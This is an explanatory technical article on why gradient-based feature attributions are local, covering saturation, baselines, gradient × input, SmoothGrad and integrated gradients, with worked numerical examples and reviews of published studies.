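# Why gradient-based attributions are local, and how to measure an input's influence across its range

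## What a gradient tells you about an input, and what it does not

Feature attribution scores each input of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, and the output might be a score for one class or a predicted price. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, mostly because the software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives. One backward pass through a trained network gives a number for every input.

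The gradient (often called saliency when drawn as a heatmap) is the list of partial derivatives of one model output with respect to the model's inputs, taken at one input point. For a model f with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the entry ∂f/∂xᵢ is the output's sensitivity to xᵢ at that point, which is the change in the output per unit change in xᵢ as that change approaches zero, with the other inputs held fixed.

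Its standing as an explanation comes from the first-order Taylor expansion. Move the input by a small step h = (h₁, …, hₙ), and

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + hₙ·∂f/∂xₙ.

The right-hand side is a linear model that has the partial derivatives as its coefficients and is tangent to f at x. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats gradients as local approximations of feature coefficients. The omitted terms grow with the square and higher powers of the step, so the approximation is good near x but is not guaranteed to be good further away. The distance over which it stays good depends on how sharply f bends, which the gradient at x does not measure.

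### Where the idea came from

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using gradients to explain single predictions when most methods described a whole training set at once. Their "local explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability at one data point. One of their models predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Epoxide groups tend to make molecules mutagenic, and almost all the non-steroid compounds containing epoxides had positive gradients for that feature. Almost all the steroids containing epoxides had gradients just below zero, which matches toxicologists' earlier finding that steroids are immune to this effect. A summary of the whole dataset could easily hide this exception.

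Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear model approximates it near any given image, so they used the weights of that approximation. They differentiated the logit, the score a network gives a class before the softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability instead. With a colour-based segmentation step added, their maps located objects with a 46.4% top-5 error in a 2013 image-recognition challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained without location labels. This is fair evidence that pixels with large gradients tend to lie on or near the object, but it doesn't show how much any pixel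 contributed to the score.

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient is the zero vector at the centre of a cluster of data points, where the probability of the class peaks, even when a single input clearly determines the point's class.

### A curve that flattens

The difficulty occurs even in a function of one input, such as f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) for x between 0 and 1. Its slope, 5·exp(−5x), falls from 5 at x = 0 to about 0.03 at x = 1.

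| x | Slope at x | Slope × x | True rise in output from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.84 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.205 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

At x = 1, the gradient accurately estimates the effect of a small step. If x increases by 0.01, the slope predicts that the output will rise by 0.00034, and the true rise is 0.00033. But if x drops from 1 to 0, the same slope predicts a fall of 0.034, while the true fall is 0.993, about 29 times as much.

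The derivative is correct in both cases, but the step length differs. Over a step from 1 to 0, the Taylor terms after the first are no longer negligible. The second-order term adds 0.084 to the fall and the third-order term adds 0.140, and each of the eight terms after the first is larger than the first. Someone who concludes from 0.034 that x hardly mattered to this prediction is using only the smallest of the first nine terms and ignoring the rest of the sum.

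Multiplying the slope by the distance from zero, as in the third column of the table, does not fix the problem. This estimate peaks at x = 0.2. Between there and x = 1, it falls to less than a tenth of its peak value while the true rise grows by more than half. Past the peak, the estimate would therefore rank inputs in the wrong order as well as understate their effects.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the rise from 0 to x equals the average slope over that interval multiplied by the interval's length. Between 0 and 1 the average slope is 0.993, but the slope at 1 is very far from that average.

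### Contributions need a baseline

The true rise in the table is a contribution, which is the share of the output difference between an input and a reference input (the baseline) that is credited to one feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents that absence, and for an object-recognition network they suggest a black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the all-zeros vector, the population mean, samples from the training data and blurred versions of the input among the common choices. A contribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated, because it is measured relative to that baseline.

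The estimate of a contribution that takes the least computation is gradient × input, the gradient multiplied by the input value, shown in the third column of the table. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that this product is the first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of zeroing the input, so it implicitly uses an all-zeros baseline. It also has every weakness of the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution* illustrates this with the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where a ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that gradient × input is therefore zero as well.

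Shrikumar and colleagues report a less artificial failure. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two specific patterns together. In the sequence they display, gradient × input missed one of the patterns, even though the network had correctly classified the sequence as positive, which requires both patterns. They were presenting a rival method, and a single sequence is weak evidence of how often this happens.

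Even where gradient × input is exact, slopes and contributions can rank inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) models an investor's capital after ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions relative to a baseline of no investment would be $105,000 and $10,000, and the first would account for most of the capital. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 shows that this is a slip.) Both rankings are correct, but an investor needs the slopes to decide where to put new money and the contributions to explain the present balance.

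A slope also depends on the input's units, because it is measured in output per unit of input. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its slope by 100 but leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. When features have different units, their ranking by raw slope therefore depends partly on those units.

### Why linearity is the dividing line

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the slope for xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, and the contribution of xᵢ relative to a baseline x′ is wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If you know xᵢ and x′ᵢ, and they differ, you can calculate either the slope or the contribution from the other.

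For a differentiable function of one input, the converse also holds. Let r(x) = (f(x) − f(x′)) / (x − x′) be the average slope between the baseline x′ and x. Suppose the slope at every x gives the contribution exactly, so that f′(x) = r(x). Then the derivative of r, which is (f′(x) − r(x)) / (x − x′), is zero everywhere away from the baseline, so r is constant on each side of it. The two constants must be equal because f is differentiable at the baseline, so f is a straight line. A curved model can therefore satisfy the equality at some points, but not everywhere.

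*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows that gradient × input scores add up exactly to the output in ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added inside each unit), even though these networks are not linear. The proof above does not cover them because they generally have a kink at the zero baseline. Scores that add up exactly can still divide the output among the inputs in a doubtful way. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at the point (2, 1). Gradient × input gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, which sums correctly, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1.

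Most networks in use have biases, and then even the sum of the input terms differs from the output. A similar gap is visible in the running example, where the tangent at x = 1 crosses the vertical axis at 0.960 while the curve itself starts from 0. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the difference is the sum of each bias multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it. They propose reporting these bias terms alongside the input terms. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this attributes the whole output to a bias and nothing to x. The terms now sum to the output, but they still don't show what the value x = 2 added.

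Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, in general, no saliency map for piecewise-linear models can depend only on the local linear piece and still account for the output. Their example is a function of two inputs that equals 3x₁ + x₂ where both inputs exceed 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ where neither does. They computed contributions relative to (0, 0) with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from that baseline to the input.

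| Point | Slopes (x₁, x₂) | Contributions (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

They find it counter-intuitive that x₂ comes out ahead at (1.5, 1.5), since the output there is three times as sensitive to x₁. Their function also drops to zero wherever exactly one input exceeds 1, which no ReLU network would do. But a continuous function, x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1), gives the same numbers, and its contributions are beyond dispute because each input has its own separate terms. At (1.5, 1.5), the terms for x₂ have added 3.5 and those for x₁ only 2.5. The disagreement is less of a paradox than it first appears, because the contributions measure what has accumulated up to that point rather than how the output would change from there.

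### Three questions behind the word "important"

Someone who asks whether an input is important may want any of three quantities, and each requires different ingredients.

| Question | Quantity | Needed besides the model | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a small change in this input do here? | Sensitivity | One input | The gradient |
| How much did this value add, compared with a baseline? | Contribution | One input and a baseline | Gradient × input as a rough estimate; integrated gradients; replacing the feature with its baseline value |
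| How much does this variable matter over all the values it takes? | Whole-range importance | A dataset or a stated distribution | Slopes or contributions combined over many inputs |

Montavon and colleagues explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution using a network that detects cars. Sensitivity scores show what makes an image "more/less a car", whereas most people looking at a heatmap want to know what makes it a car in the first place. Sensitivity is still the right quantity for some purposes. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input that cause a disruptive change in the output. Finding or resisting them requires the slopes at the actual input.

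A variable's importance across its whole range depends on how its values are distributed, so no single input determines it. For the function in the running example, the average slope is 3.16 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, but 0.058, about 55 times smaller, if x is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) notes that derivatives at single observations can be used to measure either local or whole-range importance, depending on how an analyst aggregates them. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) defines the sensitivity to a variable as the largest total variation in the output over all data points, relative to the size of the small perturbations applied to that variable. Because each perturbation is small, a measure of this kind summarises many local slopes and does not by itself give the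 effect of a large change at any one point.

The deletion test, a common check on attributions, measures features' contributions to the output. The tester removes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the output falls; a good ranking should produce a large fall. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a version for images that randomly varies the intensities of the top-ranked pixels, and Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one at a time. Adding a second input to the running example gives 1 − exp(−5x) + 0.1z. At x = z = 1, the slopes are 0.034 for x and 0.1 for z, so the gradient ranks z first. But setting z to zero lowers the output by 0.1, while setting x to zero lowers it by 0.993. The gradient therefore fails the test, even though it is accurate about small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues also raise a weakness of the test, which is that an image with altered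 pixels may look unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

### Two meanings of "global"

Papers label these distinctions inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes around the input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret use the terms in much the same way. A global attribution in this sense still concerns a single prediction, and "global" refers to the size of the change in the input.

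Most other authors instead use "local" and "global" to describe how many inputs an explanation covers. *Robust Explainability* (2021) calls a method "global" if it explains a model's overall decision-making process and "local" if it explains specific decisions. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, and Baehrens and colleagues had already contrasted their explanation vectors with a "global view" of the data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes global explanations as the result of averaging or clustering the attributions of individual samples.

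Papers use the labels "local" and "global" differently. Ancona and colleagues call integrated gradients global, Sarpong and Commey call it local, and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls methods that need a reference point, as integrated gradients does, "semi-local". Even papers that adopt the terms of Ancona and colleagues sometimes disagree. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) classifies gradient × input as global, while *GANMEX* (2020) classifies it as local. Both classifications are defensible, because the method estimates a difference from a baseline using only a local slope.

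*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) is unusually clear about which definition of "global" it follows. It notes that another is in use, and recommends comparing local and global explanations separately because they capture different things. When the term "global attribution" is left unexplained, readers can better judge its meaning from the inputs to the calculation. An attribution calculated from one input and a baseline is a contribution to one prediction, while one that pools many inputs from a dataset concerns the variable's whole range.

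## Finding out whether the gradient changes across the input's range

A gradient doesn't show how far from its own point it holds, so checking requires evaluating the model at other input values. There are four steps: varying one input across its range, scaling all the inputs together, comparing the change the slope predicts with the change that occurs, and repeating with the other inputs at different values. These steps require only running the model and differentiating it.

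### The procedure

To see whether the gradient changes, you can vary one feature of the input you want to explain in even steps across the range it takes in the data, while holding the other features at their actual values. At each step, you can record the output and its partial derivative with respect to that feature, then plot both. If the derivative stays constant, the gradient at any point describes the whole range. If the derivative falls to zero, jumps or changes sign, the gradient at a single point describes only part of the range.

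Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, used 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, which is a reasonable number to start with. You can test whether a grid is fine enough by dividing the difference between neighbouring outputs by the spacing and comparing the result with the slopes you recorded. If they disagree, the slope is changing between grid points. It also helps to check whether the sweep creates impossible combinations of values. Lowering a customer's age to 20 while keeping a 30-year account history produces a customer who cannot exist, and Sarpong and Commey regard a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation.

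A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which is too many to sweep and inspect one at a time. The second step therefore moves every input at once along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and plots f(x′ + α(x − x′)) as α goes from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, α is simply the brightness of the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, used this kind of curve to look for saturation, the flattening of the output near an input. By the chain rule, its slope is

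d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ.

This is a sum, and its terms can cancel. The function x₁ − x₂ gives a flat curve between (0, 0) and (1, 1), although its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1 throughout. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the gradients are small, so it's worth plotting the sum of the terms' absolute values next to it.

For the third step, multiply the gradient at x by steps of increasing length and compare the predictions with what the model does. The function 1 − exp(−5x) from the previous section gives these figures for decreases from x = 1:

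| Decrease in x | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00034 | 0.00035 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0044 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 29 |

The last column shows how far the gradient holds. Here it is usable for a step of a hundredth of the range but off by 30% for a tenth. Testing several step lengths is better than testing only the full distance, because the gradient's prediction can match a curved function at the far end by chance. For x + 0.1·(cos(2πx) − 1), the slope at x = 1 predicts the fall to x = 0 exactly, even though the slope varies between 0.37 and 1.63 along the way.

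The last step is to repeat the sweep with the other inputs set to different values, such as those in a few dozen other rows of the dataset, because a single sweep can't show whether the gradient depends on them. For the function x₁·x₂, every sweep of x₁ gives a straight line with slope x₂, so the gradient is constant within each sweep but could be 0.1 in one and 5 in another. If the curves from different settings are vertical shifts of one another, the input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs, whereas differences in shape or slope show that its gradient changes with them.

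### What makes a slope go flat

The simplest cause is a ceiling, as in the clipped ramp 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section. A sweep from 0 to 2 shows a slope of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, which over a distance of 2 gives the true rise of 1. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use the same example but print the contribution as 2, which would require a slope of 1 the whole way.)

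A ceiling that several inputs share is harder to detect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing either input leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Gradients and single-input removal therefore both misleadingly indicate that neither input matters, even though removing the two together lowers the output to 0.

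The single-input sweep fails here too. With x₂ at 1, sweeping x₁ from 0 to 1 gives a horizontal line, as it would for an input the model ignored. Scaling both inputs together gives min(1, 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and then flattens. Setting x₂ to 0 and sweeping x₁ again gives a slope of 1. So the second and fourth steps of the procedure both detect an effect that the first step misses. DeepLIFT, the remedy proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces slopes with differences from a reference input.

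Removing inputs one at a time can also overstate their effects. If the function is min(x₁, x₂), then at (1, 1) removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0. The two effects add up to 2, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the effect of ablating (removing or blanking) a feature depends on whether the model needs all of the features or any one of them.

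The softmax at a classifier's output is another source of flatness. Write the softmax probability of a class as p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + K), where z is the class's logit and K is the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. Differentiating gives dp/dz = p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0062 at p = 0.9938, about 40 times smaller. The gradient of the probability therefore shrinks as the network becomes more confident, regardless of the evidence behind that confidence.

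The same factor multiplies the gradient for every input. If the inputs affect all the logits, the chain rule gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)·(∂z/∂xᵢ − mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the average of the other logits' derivatives with respect to xᵢ, weighted by the probabilities of their classes. The factor p(1 − p) therefore makes the whole map fainter without reordering it. Differentiating the logit removes the factor, and also removes mᵢ, which can reorder the map. The logit's gradient answers a slightly different question, since it ignores whether a pixel raises the rival classes just as much.

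Similar factors inside a network distort attributions more because they differ from unit to unit. A sigmoid unit with output s has slope s(1 − s), and a tanh unit with output t has slope 1 − t². At an output of 0.99, these slopes are about 0.01 and 0.02. Recurrent networks use such units as gates on their memory, and Shrikumar and colleagues identified these gates in 2016 as a place where gradients vanish. Attention weights in language models can saturate for the same reason.

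### Thresholds make the estimate jump

The gradient understates a feature's contribution when the output has reached a ceiling, but gradient × input can overstate it when the input is just past a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues also give the example of ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient are both zero, so gradient × input is zero. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so gradient × input is 10.01, about a thousand times the input's actual contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The difference of 10 comes from the bias of −10, which gradient × input leaves out.

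In a sweep, the output curve is continuous but bends at x = 10, where its slope jumps. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of such a bend get very different attribution scores. A network of ReLU units has a great many of these bends.

### Similar outputs, different slopes

Two models with almost the same outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a model's output changes it by at most 0.01, which would be hard to notice in an accuracy test. But the derivative of the added term is 10·cos(1000x), so the slope changes by up to 10. If the slope was 1 everywhere before, it now ranges from −9 to 11. In general, adding a ripple of height A and frequency ω changes the output by up to A and the slope by up to Aω, so even when A is tiny, a high enough ω can make the change in slope as large as you like.

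This ripple repeats every 0.0063, while 256 points between −2 and 2 are 0.0157 apart. A sweep on that grid would show a nearly smooth output curve and slopes scattered over a wide band. The slopes would also disagree with the differences between neighbouring outputs, so you could tell that the grid is too coarse.

The same freedom is greater when the data do not fill the input space. Photographs, for example, occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. The 2020 paper *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* treats such data as lying on a surface. It states a theorem that a function defined on the surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any derivatives at right angles to the surface. So even knowing the model's output at every realistic input would leave part of the gradient undetermined, as does training that only rewards correct outputs on such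 inputs.

Balduzzi and colleagues built untrained networks with a single input, a single output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and plotted the slope at 256 input values. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one point to the next. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which the slope at one point is unrelated to the slope at the next. They call this effect shattering.

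They also proved that, in networks of this general type, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between a unit and the output. For L = 24 that is about 0.00000006. The correlation is much higher in residual networks, where connections skip past layers and carry activations forward unchanged. Without further normalisation it is (3/4)^L, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, and a suitable weighting of each layer's contribution, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for such a network with 100 layers.

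This result is for networks with random weights, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. I wouldn't read the figure for 24 layers as a description of any network in use.

Trained networks show a milder version of the same roughness. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved a photograph such a short way in a random direction in pixel space that the first and last images look identical. The trained classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. The paper shows this for one pixel in one image, which demonstrates that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

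Someone can exploit this roughness to produce a misleading map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for a barely visible change to an image that would turn its attribution map into one they had chosen. They minimised the distance between the changed image's map and the target map, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. A ReLU network has no useful second derivative for this search, so they used a smooth approximation of the network, then tested the result on the original. In one example, the changed picture of a dog has the map of a cat.

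They ran this on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, using a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Integrated gradients was among the six, so averaging slopes along a path does not prevent this kind of manipulation. The altered images took thousands of search steps to produce, so the experiment measures what an adversary can do rather than how unstable the map of an ordinary photograph is.

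Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the surface formed by all the inputs that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface curves sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. They prove that, for a smooth version of the network, the direction changes by at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. Reducing the curvature should therefore make the attribution map more stable, and in their experiments it largely restored the original map.

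### SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood

Smilkov and colleagues proposed a simpler way to steady the map. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no known correct map for comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues later proved that, for a one-layer network, this averaging is nearly the same as replacing each ReLU with a smooth version.

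The averaging nearly eliminates a ripple's effect on the slope. When the added ripple is 0.01·sin(1000x), averaging over noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 reduces that effect from as much as 10 to less than 0.0001.

SmoothGrad does very little for saturation. Take the clipped ramp at x = 2 again, and suppose x ranges from 0 to 2 in the data. With 20% noise, σ is 0.4, and only 0.6% of the noisy copies land below x = 1, where the slope is 1. The averaged slope is therefore 0.006, while the true average between the baseline and the input is 0.5. More noise wouldn't raise the averaged slope to 0.5, because the noise is centred on x = 2 and more than half of the copies always land above x = 1, where the slope is 0. SmoothGrad helps near a bend, but it's still a local method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes its attributions as slightly less local than those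 of the plain gradient, and Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of σ as a trade-off between locality and stability.

Adding noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A black pixel has the lowest possible value, so half of its noisy copies fall below the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, and reports a share as high as 12.62%. The textbook's version keeps every noisy image within the valid range.

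### The 2016 Inception study

Whether saturation matters in practice depends on how often real inputs lie on a flat stretch. The best-known early evidence comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who studied Inception, a 22-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet.

They began with a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. To test whether the network was using those areas, they blacked them out. The label stayed the same and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. When they recomputed the gradients, most of the large ones still lay outside the camera. They concluded that the blacked-out areas were irrelevant and that the gradients did not show which parts of the image mattered.

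"Irrelevant" is a little strong, because the blacked-out areas seem to have counted somewhat against the label. The probability had almost no room to rise, but the odds went from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1. Those areas clearly weren't what made the network recognise a camera, so the main conclusion still holds. The softmax factor can't explain the misplaced highlights either, since it dims every pixel equally.

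Next they took 30 random ImageNet images and scaled each one from black to full brightness. The probability of the winning class flattened for every image, and for most of them at about α = 0.2, a fifth of the original brightness. It flattened even for images whose final probability was well below 1, so the upper limit of 1 was not the only cause. The logits also flattened, as did the activations in intermediate layers, which moved little closer to their final values with further increases in brightness.

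For the camera photograph, they also mapped the gradient at each brightness. At low values of α, the largest gradients were on the camera, and the average gradient was far larger than at full brightness, where it was close to zero. The area above the camera became prominent only as α increased. Most of the rise in the score therefore happened while the largest gradients were on the camera, and the map at full brightness shows the gradients that remained after the score had stopped rising.

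Two broader comparisons support this reading. On 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the score more than blacking out the 5,000 that the gradient ranked highest. On 82 of 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the object, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box, although the average difference was only 8.4 percentage points. Neither comparison is decisive. The paper warns that blacked-out images are unnatural inputs for the network and that an object's surroundings can be legitimate evidence.

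The brightness curves may flatten simply because Inception had learned to recognise dim photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it natural that the network should tolerate changes in brightness. If so, the flat stretch may be specific to brightness, and scaling from a different baseline might give a different curve. The gradient at full brightness would still be a poor measure of the input's contribution relative to black, because it misses the rise that took place at lower brightness.

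The other two networks in the study saturated less uniformly. One predicted whether molecules were active against a biological target. For 25 active molecules, the curve was flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1, but a gradient taken at the input would still miss most of the rise. The other was a recurrent language model that predicted the next word from the previous ten. As α scaled the vectors representing those ten words, the curves fluctuated at intermediate values and went flat near α = 1. In one sentence, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after the word "more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated gradients score was 0.66.

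It may seem surprising that a well-trained network is so flat, because saturated units slow down learning. The paper's hypothesis, which it does not test, is that the gradients for important features are large early in training and flatten once the network has learned those features well.

### Evidence from later networks

Walker and colleagues plotted similar curves for later ImageNet classifiers. In one example, the logit rose from 0 to 7.2 between α = 0 and α = 0.2, much as the Inception curves had. The softmax cannot have caused this pattern, because logits are computed before the softmax is applied.

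For current language models, the evidence is less direct and is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares attribution methods on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The test replaces the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest with zero vectors and measures how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls. Each model was tested on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English.

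Gradient × input scored as well as or better than integrated gradients in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. If saturation were severe, integrated gradients should score much higher. In two of the three combinations where integrated gradients did score higher, the difference was 0.01, which is no larger than the stated error. The third difference was clearer, at 1.34 against 1.17 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on translation. On last-word prediction with the smallest Gemma model, gradient × input scored 1.56 against 0.69 for integrated gradients.

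This is good evidence that a local slope can rank tokens usefully in these models, but weaker evidence that the models don't saturate. Saturation that shrinks every slope by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged, and removing the top-ranked tokens doesn't test whether the scores have the right size. The comparison also approximated each path with 20 points, which may have been too few if the slope changes quickly.

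*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models while they run, reports the opposite preference. It names saturation as a weakness of plain gradients and finds integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the other two methods it tried. It did not test gradient × input, so the two results can both be right.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. One was a convolutional network, like Inception, and seven were variants of the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. The ranking of the methods on the convolutional network did not reliably carry over to the transformers. The study measured the quality of the attribution maps rather than saturation, but its result is a reason not to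 assume that a modern transformer's output flattens at a fifth of full brightness because Inception's did. Running the scaling curve on the model in question takes a few dozen evaluations per image.

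## Computing integrated gradients

The slope at an input can be a poor guide to the slopes on the way there, so integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope over the whole distance from the baseline. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the straight line from x′ (α = 0) to x (α = 1). Multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ turns this average slope into a change in output, so the attribution has the same units as the output. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however large its partial derivatives are.

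Economists had this formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. It comes from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and one of its uses is dividing the cost of a joint project among the participants. In that use, f(x) is the cost of meeting the participants' demands x₁, …, xₙ, and the baseline is zero demand. If all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their final levels, and each participant pays the marginal cost of its own extra units at every stage, the total it pays is its Aumann–Shapley share. If the cost depends only on the total demand, everyone pays the same price per unit.

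### Why the attributions add up

IG satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To see why, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

The chain rule gives g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that sum term by term gives

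f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

Networks with ReLUs have kinks where the slope doesn't exist, so the proof needs a condition on f. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) require f to be continuous, and differentiable except on a set of points with zero volume. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this condition is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Its average slope would be zero, so integrated gradients would attribute none of the climb to the input.

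They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast its output can change, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. ReLU networks meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on the input and the baseline.

The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole path runs along the kink at x₁ = x₂. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) notes that IG is undefined there. Software will return an answer anyway. Suppose a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software uses a slope of 0 for a ReLU at its kink, as it usually does. Then x₂ gets all the credit. If the network computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ instead, x₁ gets all the credit. In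 both cases the attributions add up to 1, as they should, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the problem.

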